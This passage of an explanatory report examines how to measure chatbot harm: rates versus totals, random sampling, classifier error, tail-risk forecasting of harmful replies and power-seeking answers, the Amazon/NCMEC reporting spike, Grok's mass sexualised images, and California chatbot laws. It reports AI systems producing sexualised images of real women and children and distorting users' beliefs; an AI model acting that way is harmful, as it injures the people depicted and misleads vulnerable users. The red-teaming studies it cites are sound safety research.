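Anthropic has published rates from real conversations instead of tests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or a user might let it make many of their personal decisions.

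Anthropic puts the rate of severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, but adds that "even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people". Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they measured, about 76,000 of these would carry a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user.

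These totals are illustrations, not estimates for any actual service. The rates come from Claude, but the assumed traffic is closer to ChatGPT's, and Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary between companies because their models and users differ. They also measured mainly potential harm. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, which would be 48,000 a day on the imaginary chatbot. The true figure may be higher, since people often don't realise a chatbot has misled them, or don't return to tell it.

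The average also covers topics with very different levels of risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk. Almost no software development conversations did, and they made up about 40% of the total. If coding conversations contributed no severe cases of distorted belief, the rate among the other 60% would be about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,300. If programmers then doubled their use of the imaginary chatbot and nobody else changed their behaviour, the overall rate would drop to about 1 in 1,800, but there would still be 76,000 severe cases a day.

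### Four causes of a falling rate

A company may report a lower harm rate because it made its model safer, but also because its harmless use grew, its mix of users changed, or it changed the denominator. The table applies each cause to the invented service from earlier, lowering its harm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 each time.

| Cause | Measure of use | Conversations mentioning suicide | Harmful outputs | Harm per exposure |
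|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million conversations | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Better safeguards | 1 million conversations | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| More harmless use | 2 million conversations | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Changed mix of users | 1 million conversations | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| Changed denominator | 2 million messages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

More harmless use can lower the harm rate by dilution, but only better safeguards make a person who mentions suicide less likely to receive a harmful response. OpenAI's 65% reduction is a claim about better safeguards, and its test results support it because the earlier and later models faced the same type of difficult conversation.

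A changed mix of users is harder to judge, because the total falls too. In the table, half of the people who discuss suicide have left, and the same number of people doing office work have replaced them. If those who left have stopped using chatbots, harmful outputs have fallen overall. If they have moved to a companion app with weaker safeguards, harmful outputs may have risen, but the new ones count towards another company's total. In either case, a regulator who looked only at the first company would see its harm rate and harm total halve.

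The mix of requests can change substantially within a couple of years. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice has overtaken writing as the most common type of request, at 28.1%, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. If requests for advice are riskier than requests to draft emails or fix code, this shift would raise ChatGPT's harm rate even with no change to the model. Coding appears to be a far larger part of Claude's use than of ChatGPT's, although the categories aren't identical. Any gap between the two companies' overall harm rates would therefore partly reflect differences between their customers.

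In the last row of the table, the company has switched from counting conversations to counting messages, with two messages in each conversation. In practice, the rate can fall much further. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users but 0.03% of messages. A company that switched from the first measure to the second could report a reduction of 80% or more without changing its service. A new definition of harm can similarly lower the numerator. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones because it keeps refining its definitions and methods.

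When several causes operate at once, the overall rate can fall while the service becomes more dangerous. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations a day, 50,000 of them about relationships, and 8% of the relationship conversations are harmful. If the other topics are harmless, that makes 4,000 harmful conversations a day, or 0.4% of the total. A year later, the chatbot has 2 million conversations a day, mostly because more programmers use it. Only 60,000 are about relationships, but a worse model now responds harmfully in 10% of them. There are now 6,000 harmful conversations a day, 50% more than before, but the overall rate has fallen to 0.3%.

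Separate figures for each topic would show the problem, because the rate for relationships has risen from 8% to 10%. Sharma and colleagues made this kind of comparison using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment rose during that period. High-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change in topics did not explain the whole increase.

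The researchers could not determine what caused the rise. It sped up around the time Anthropic released new models, but users may also have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to give feedback. Dilution may also have reversed if users had less reason to rate ordinary conversations as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, which would make risky conversations a larger share of the sample. The rate would then rise even if the number of risky conversations stayed the same.

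Added coding or homework use doesn't affect harm per exposure, but a change in the people who count as exposed can. Suppose another 10,000 people a day begin to mention suicide to the invented service, mostly in passing or for a school essay, and all of them receive good responses. Exposure doubles and harm per exposure falls from 10% to 5%, as it could with better safeguards. The original 10,000 users still receive 1,000 harmful responses a day, but under Mengesha and colleagues' scheme the trend would be "Mitigating".

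## Estimating the total from tests and samples

Nobody can read all of a large chatbot's conversations. Reading a billion of them at one minute each would take more than 8,000 people working full-time for a year. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the OpenAI group that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages is tiny and cannot keep up. The harm total for a large service is therefore an estimate. The company knows the number of conversations from its logs, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the harm rate. For a billion conversations, an error of one in a million in the rate changes the estimated total by 1,000 harmful outputs.

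### Random sampling and the rule of three

The most direct method is to draw conversations at random, have people read them, and scale up the result. If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a random million will contain about 100 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of 100,000 in a billion. By chance, the sample could easily contain 80 or 120, so the estimate has a margin of about 20% either way. The margin depends on how many harmful conversations the sample contains, so rarer harms need larger samples.

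Sometimes none turn up. The total could still be large, but a clean sample puts an upper bound on it. If the true harm rate is p, the chance that n random conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−np) when p is small. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have made a clean sample less than 5% likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this rules out rates for which np is more than 3:

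95% upper bound on the harm rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. The table applies it to three sample sizes.

| Random conversations read, none harmful | Upper bound on harm rate | Upper bound in a billion conversations | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1 month for one person |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 | 8 years for one person |
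| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 250 years for one person |

To show that fewer than 100 conversations in a billion are harmful, a company would need to read about 30 million in a row without finding a harmful one. If it found one, it could show only that fewer than about 158 in a billion are harmful, and it would have to read another 17 million without finding a second to get back to 100. Safety tests are much smaller than this. Even a perfect score on the 12,000 private prompts in MLCommons' benchmark could not rule out a rate of up to 250,000 harmful conversations in a billion, and this figure assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real use, which they are not.

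A company can save effort by sampling more heavily where harm is likely. Suppose that 10 million of the billion conversations mention suicide. To show that fewer than 100 of these contain a harmful response, the company needs about 300,000 clean samples from that group, instead of 30 million from all traffic. But those samples provide no information about the other 990 million conversations. If the company finds the group with a keyword search, it will also miss users who never type the keywords.

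The rule of three assumes that the company draws each conversation independently from the whole log and that reviewers recognise harm. Taking many conversations from a few users breaks the first assumption, because one person's conversations tend to be alike. The bound also applies only to the period the sample covers, because a new model or a new jailbreak could change the rate later.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

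Most safety tests collect one reply to each prompt, but a model's replies vary, so a prompt the model refused in the test may get a harmful reply later. Suppose a million queries include 1,000 that each have a 1% chance of a harmful reply, and the others each have a one-in-a-million chance. The expected total is 11 harmful outputs, and the 1,000 dangerous queries account for 10 of them. A test of 1,000 random queries with one reply each would have about a 1% chance of finding a harmful reply.

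Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows a specified behaviour, such as giving usable instructions for making a poison. Many prompts that the model nearly always refuses still have an elicitation probability slightly above zero. Most of the danger often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the set gets larger, so researchers can forecast them.

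In an invented example of the forecast, a test uses 1,000 prompts. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10^6, and the top 0.1% of at least 1 in 10^4, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should then produce the behaviour about one time in 60, although no prompt in the test came close to that rate.

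Jones and colleagues use the ten highest values in the test instead of two. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score of at least ψ) = aψ + b

They then extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts they expect in real use. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

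The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all of the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they falsely reassure a company.

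These tests mostly measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted any reply that contained a key term. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5. The method was also more accurate than the bell curve at forecasting how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

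None of these forecasts gives the total number of harmful outputs. The closest is what Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour. Forecasts of it from 1,000 prompts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. Aggregate risk can't be used to check a limit on the total, because it is 63% when the expected number of harmful outputs is 1 and almost 100% whether the expected number is 10 or 10,000. It may still be the most important figure for a catastrophic harm. Adding up the forecast elicitation probabilities would give an expected total, but Jones and colleagues did not test how accurate that sum would be.

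The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts in real use. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. They never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested, since checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

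Measuring a small elicitation probability takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, openly available models on the same 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely reply. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

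Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They adjust the copy's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, which makes harmful replies common enough to study. They then correct the estimate by weighting each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely to produce a certain reply, that reply counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, while ordinary sampling with that many replies would probably have found no harmful ones.

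The saving applies to repeated replies to a known prompt, so it would not reduce the 30 million conversations in the earlier table to 1.5 million. The method doesn't predict which prompts users will send, and the exact wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rephrasing raised the chance that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, would give a harmful reply from less than one in a million to 19%. The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which an outside auditor may not have. Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before they answer, and they say a realistic model of ordinary users' prompts would be a valuable next step.

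### Benchmark results multiplied by prevalence

Yu and colleagues take the mix of requests from real traffic and the failure rate from a benchmark, then multiply the two. This can change which harm looks largest. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of test requests for sexual content (80.6%) and those involving violence or extremism (84.8%). But sexual content made up 5.93% of queries in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations, and violence or extremism only 0.79%. By this method, a billion queries would include about 11.5 million unrefused requests for sexual content and 1.2 million for violence or extremism.

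The calculation assumes that the test requests in each category are as hard to handle safely as real ones. Benchmark designers often choose requests likely to cause failures, which would make the estimate too high. This probably happened with Mengesha and colleagues' estimate for self-harm. A test with one question and one answer would make the estimate too low if real users keep pressing after the first answer, as they sometimes can.

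It also assumes that WildChat's users resemble those of the service in question, and that every request the model fails to refuse leads to harm. Some of the 11.5 million would presumably be requests for legal adult fiction. The calculation omits harmful replies to innocent questions because it starts with requests that the model ought to refuse. Yu and colleagues warn that datasets like WildChat have sampling biases, and they present the results as rough comparisons between risks.

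A perfect test score can also make the estimated total too low. Claude 3 Sonnet refused every test request about self-harm, so its estimated total is zero for any amount of traffic. If the test had 100 such requests, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 3%. Self-harm made up 0.05% of WildChat queries, so up to 15,000 unrefused self-harm requests per billion queries would be consistent with the perfect score.

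Prevalence data may not exist for the category a regulator cares about. In another example, Yu and colleagues consider a platform with 3.65 million queries a year and a model that fails 0.6% of tests in which users try to trick it into infringing copyright. About 1% of WildChat queries were attempts to trick a model, but no reliable figure existed for the share that concerned copyright. The researchers used the whole 1%, which implies about 220 failures a year. If only a tenth of the attempts concerned copyright, there would be about 22.

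Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell short of a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because it had an estimated 46,200 such conversations a month, compared with 2,300 for Anthropic's. These estimates depend on an assumed number of conversations per teenager and an approximate measure of each company's reach. The grading was also uncertain, because an AI evaluator graded every response and its grades exactly matched a human expert's on 77% of the 30 responses the expert checked.

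### Classifiers on live traffic

A company can also run an automated classifier on every conversation and count how many it flags. The company then doesn't have to guess what users ask for, but when harm is rare, most of the flags are false alarms, even if the classifier is accurate.

Suppose 100,000 of a billion conversations are harmful, or 1 in 10,000. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90,000 harmful conversations and 999,900 harmless ones, about 1.09 million in all. About 92% of the flags are wrong, because there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A company that reported the number of flags as the total number of harmful conversations would overstate the total almost 11-fold.

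Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with imperfect tests for rare diseases, and the standard correction works for both. The share of conversations that the classifier flags is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

share flagged = catch rate × harm rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − harm rate)

Rearranging this gives the harm rate:

harm rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

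In the example, (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) comes to 1 in 10,000, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a slight error in the false-alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. The table shows what happens if the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but the actual rate is a little higher or lower. The true harm total is 100,000 in every row.

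| True false-alarm rate | Conversations flagged | Corrected estimate of the harm total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 990,000 | −11,000 |
| 0.10% | 1,090,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.11% | 1,190,000 | 211,000 |

If the assumed false-alarm rate is off by one per 10,000 harmless conversations, the estimate can double or become negative. An error in the catch rate matters much less. If the classifier caught 80% of harmful conversations instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate would fall only to about 89,000.

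To keep the error from false alarms to about 11,000 harmful conversations in either direction, the company would have to test the classifier on about 38 million conversations known to be harmless. It would also have to repeat the test as its traffic changed, because more users writing crime stories could raise the false-alarm rate without any rise in crime. A company also can't safely use an error rate measured on another model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that an automated judge marked 40% of one model's replies as breaches when a human check found none of them harmful, and that such errors differed between models.

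Having people check a random sample of the flags is cheaper and doesn't require knowing the false-alarm rate. If they read 10,000 of the 1.09 million flags, they should find about 830 that are truly harmful. That would mean the classifier caught about 90,000 harmful conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 6,000.

The 10,000 harmful conversations that the classifier missed are harder to estimate because they are scattered among 999 million unflagged ones. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations would contain only one of them on average. If it contained none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 30,000 missed conversations. Together, the two samples would place the total between roughly 85,000 and 125,000. That range might be narrow enough to check a limit of 200,000, but not one of 100,000.

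### Detected harm and the search for it

Amazon's scans of its AI training data had an even higher share of false alarms. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon says it scanned billions of pieces of public content for child sexual abuse material and flagged 1,098,047 of them. Human reviewers confirmed 4,376, so 99.6% of the flags were wrong. The false-alarm rate was still low, at fewer than 6 per 10,000 items scanned if "billions" means at least two billion.

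Amazon had already removed the flagged items from its training data and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house that makes such reports available to the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon.

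This explanation took months to become public. In September, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) reported that AI-related reports had "soared" from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025, and included this among "crime trends". *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, traces the confusion to a box marked "Generative AI" on the reporting form, which companies tick both for AI-made images and for old images found in training data. Newspapers and a press release for a Senate bill presented the reports as evidence of a surge in AI-made images, but none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-made material.

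The jump in 2025 therefore largely reflected how Amazon searched. Its AI division filed an average of 84 reports a day in 2024, and Pfefferkorn puts the figure for early 2025 at more than 2,000 a day. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company used "an over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would not contain enough information to act on. Amazon has since retracted the false reports and says it improved its detection in 2026. If the 2026 count is lower, the reason could simply be that Amazon is raising fewer false alarms.

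The remaining reports are also hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) uses a figure that appears to leave out Amazon's reports, and notes that many of the rest do not show what part AI played. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed AI-made abuse material, generated it or tried to generate it. Another 133,000 contained too little information to show how AI was used.

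Companies can miss harm as well as overstate it. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, but the companies that submitted the reports labelled only about 11,000 that way. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025 after a new law required companies to report it, and NCMEC says the new figures more realistically reflect a problem that already existed.

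OpenAI sent NCMEC about 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier, according to MediaPost's *Amazon finds child sex abuse material*. ChatGPT's weekly users increased less than tenfold over 2024 and 2025, so growth in users can explain only a small part of the rise. People may have misused the service more, or OpenAI may have found more of the misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new detection tool that the company released in November 2026. If other companies adopt it, their report counts may rise too.

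Correcting Amazon's numbers does not show that AI-made abuse material is rare or stable. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 6,310 images of it in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The IWF's count also depends on how hard its analysts look, but Amazon's scanning threshold could not have caused that increase.

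### Limits that do not reward looking less

A limit on detected harm would give companies a reason to detect less of it. Suppose a company has 100,000 harmful conversations a year, confirms 90,000 of them, and faces a limit of 50,000. It could improve its safeguards, or switch to a classifier that catches only 45% and report 45,000. American reporting law has a similar weakness, because it requires companies to report only the abuse material they become aware of. If Amazon had never scanned its training data, it would have had almost nothing to report from it.

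A rate-based limit has the same flaw, because detecting half as many harmful conversations halves both the measured harm rate and the measured total. The flaw is therefore a problem with counting detections and doesn't favor rates over totals.

One remedy is to base the official total on a fixed random sample. The regulator would decide in advance how many conversations to draw, how to draw them, what counts as harmful and who reads them. The company would still run its classifiers to block users and alert the police, but the total would not use the classifiers' results. The company could then improve detection without appearing more harmful, and could not lower its total by searching less.

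The regulator could also reward larger samples by requiring the upper bound of the estimate, not just the estimate itself, to be below the limit. Suppose a company has a billion conversations, 100,000 of them harmful, and the limit is 120,000 harmful conversations. A sample of 100,000 conversations would typically contain 10 harmful ones, and the 95% upper bound on the total would be about 170,000, so the company would fail. A sample of 10 million would typically contain 1,000 harmful ones, and the upper bound would be about 105,000, so the company would pass.

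Fixed sampling works only if the company cannot skew the sample, so an outside auditor should draw it from the full log. Otherwise the company could leave out a product or delete conversations first. The auditor could also plant invented harmful conversations among the real ones to measure how many the reviewers miss. When a company changes its classifier or its definition of harm, running the old and new versions on the same conversations would show how much of any change in the count comes from the switch. Amazon's human review was useful, but it covered only items that the scan had flagged, so it could not show how much abuse material the scan had missed.

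Sampling has its own drawbacks. Strangers would have to read many private conversations, and there may be no log to sample when people run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. A fixed sample of a million conversations is large enough to measure a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. But if a harm occurs 100 times in a billion, nine out of ten such samples would contain no cases, so a regulator would have to rely on forecasts or on whatever the company detects.

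## What a limit should count: outputs, people, incidents or expected harm

A regulator that wants to limit total harm has to decide what to count. If someone uses a chatbot to make 500 sexual images of the same woman over a weekend, the regulator could count 500 harmful outputs, one victim or one incident. It could also estimate the expected harm, meaning the damage the images are likely to do.

### Outputs: the Grok images

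Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network X. When a user asks the account to alter a photo, it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photos, and requests surged on 31 December after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

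The Times used two AI models to estimate how many of these were sexualised, based on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images of women, the other classified the images as sexual or not, and people checked a selection of the results. The Times concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, probably sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about 3 million of the 4.6 million images from the period were sexualised.

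Sampling error in CCDH's total, about plus or minus 30,000, explains almost none of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million. The two groups counted different things. The Times counted only images of women and estimated conservatively. CCDH included men and children, and classed an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. That definition would include a picture of a consenting adult in a swimsuit.

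The estimate for children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. CCDH scaled these up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone means the total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and CCDH's definition may be wider than the legal one.

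The share of images that were sexualised may hardly have changed during the surge. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of a sample of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. If the share was also about half in the nine days before Musk's post, Grok made roughly 156,000 such images in those days. The Times's figure of 1.8 million would then be more than 11 times as high, though sexualised images would make up a slightly smaller share of the total. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and the AI Forensics sample includes the first two days of the surge. But the surge might never have exceeded a limit on the share of sexualised images, whereas it would have immediately exceeded a daily limit set anywhere near December's daily total.

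On 8 January, X restricted image-making by Grok's account to paying users, and the following week it said it would block requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. By mid-January, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images on X. But a count of public posts would miss the far more explicit images that Grok's own website and app could still produce.

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Ofcom, the British media regulator, began deciding in October 2026 whether X had met its legal duties to protect people from illegal content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December, when an EU ban on AI tools that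 undress people took effect. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

These investigations are about whether X took adequate precautions, and they don't depend on a maximum number of images. A requirement to report daily totals could still have helped. Within a day or two, regulators could have seen that Grok's output had risen from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000, instead of waiting three weeks for outside estimates.

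A simple count works well for sexualised images because the harm adds up one victim at a time. Each image Grok doesn't make spares somebody, even if it still makes the other 3 million. The same is true of scam messages and false accusations. A simple count works less well when some outputs are much worse than others.

### Grading outputs by severity

CCDH's total counts an output showing a woman in a bikini the same as one showing a sexualised child. One remedy is to weight outputs by severity. Koessler and colleagues note that severity scales can be based on deaths, injuries or economic damage, or on harmful events such as the creation of a deepfake.

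The result depends largely on the weights. If an image of a child counts 10 times as much as one of an adult, images of children make up 7% of CCDH's weighted total. That share rises to 44% if it counts 100 times as much, and to 89% at 1,000 times. The correct weight can't be measured, so a regulator would have to defend its choice on moral grounds.

A weighted total also lets a company trade one harm for another. At a weight of 100, Grok could make one more sexualised image of a child for every 100 fewer images of adults in swimwear without changing the total. Separate limits for each grade would prevent this, and the limit for the worst grade could be zero. The boundaries between grades would still matter. After X's changes in January, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still made images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

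### When one output is enough

Counting outputs is a poor way to measure the harm from something like a working recipe for a weapon. Anyone who has the recipe can use it repeatedly and share it, so the first output may cause nearly all the harm. A limit of 100 recipes a year would be unacceptable, and cutting the number from 100 to 50 would achieve very little.

For these harms, the important number is the aggregate risk, the chance that the model gives out at least one usable recipe. Recipes after the first mostly don't add to the harm. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a usable recipe. The chance of at least one is about 1% over 10 million conversations, 10% over 100 million and 63% over a billion. A rate-based limit of one in a billion would permit all three levels of risk, because the harm rate is the same in each case.

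A recipe is also only part of an attack. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker has to complete every necessary stage, so the overall chance of success is found by multiplying together the chance of completing each stage, given success in the earlier ones. Chatbots mainly help with information, while some stages require materials or practical laboratory skill. If a chatbot raised the chance of completing the planning stage from 20% to 80% and the other chances stayed the same, the overall chance of success would quadruple, but that could mean a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000.

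Some stages can be completed in several ways. If an attacker can obtain materials in three ways, a calculation based on only one of them will make the attack look harder than it is. Whether 4 in 100,000 is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how many would die if they succeeded. Anterola and colleagues don't estimate either number because they consider the evidence on biological attacks too thin.

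### People and crisis notices

A limit could count the people harmed, so that a woman who appears in 500 images counts once. Mr. Deepfakes, formerly one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 videos per person. If Grok's images had the same ratio, the Times's 1.8 million would show about 160,000 women, but no one has published a count of the women affected.

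The drawback of counting people is that a company could harm the same person again without adding to its total. Counts of people are also hard to add up over time. If 1.2 million ChatGPT users showed suicidal intent every week for a year, the number of different people could be anything from 1.2 million to 62 million, depending on how many were the same from week to week. Counts of outputs don't have this problem, because each output happens only once.

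California will instead count how often chatbot companies issue crisis referrals. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies that operate them must have a protocol to keep content that promotes or discusses suicide and self-harm from reaching users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or similar service. From 1 July 2027, the companies must report each year how many of these referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention must publish the data.

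A notice is a safeguard, so the number of notices can rise because the safeguard is working better. The table shows three different reasons why a hypothetical service's notices could rise from 5,000 to 9,000.

| Cause | Conversations with suicidal thoughts | Share detected | Notices issued | Conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Better detection | 10,000 | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 |
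| More users at risk | 18,000 | 50% | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 4,000 notices to users not at risk | 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 | 5,000 |

Better detection leaves far fewer people without a referral, while growth in the number of users at risk leaves nearly twice as many without one. The state would receive the same count of notices in both cases. A limit on notices would be a mistake, because the easiest way to comply would be to detect fewer people in distress. The count also doesn't show how the chatbot behaved, since a chatbot could display a hotline number and then encourage self-harm.

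An earlier version of the bill came closer to counting harmful outputs. It would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot brought up suicide, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 243* (2025). The first count measures exposure. The second includes some harmful responses but also good ones, because a chatbot that asks a distressed user about suicide may be doing what a crisis counsellor would do. The earlier version also required regular independent audits, which the final law does not.

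The final law also limits the annual reports to the number of notices and a description of the company's protocols. California will therefore publish totals without the number of users or conversations, so readers won't be able to calculate a rate from them. If one company issues ten times as many notices as another, it might have ten times as many users.

Another part of SB 243 works more like a total-based limit. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A company's potential liability grows with the number of violations, and additional harmless conversations don't reduce it. But enforcing this part of the law depends on injured people discovering the violation and suing.

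California has since added a second law, SB 1119, which requires companies to determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists an amendment to the section that requires crisis notices, but not to the section that requires companies to count them. If the amendment changes when companies have to send a notice, the count will change even if users and chatbots behave as before.

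### Incidents and the 50-person threshold

Laws on catastrophic risk count harm by incident. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets two thresholds for harm "arising from a single incident": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a listed type of conduct, such as expert-level help in making or releasing chemical weapons.

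Anterola and colleagues read the definition as requiring the deaths, like the property damage, to come from a "single incident", which seems the better reading. If those words applied only to property damage, the list of conduct would too, because it describes what the model does in that incident. The definition would then cover almost any way a model could contribute to 50 deaths.

Under this definition, deaths in separate incidents never add up to a catastrophe, just as separate frauds don't. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides in a year, more than 50 people would have died, but no single incident would have killed more than one. The deaths wouldn't count as a catastrophe, even if there were 600 or 6,000 of them.

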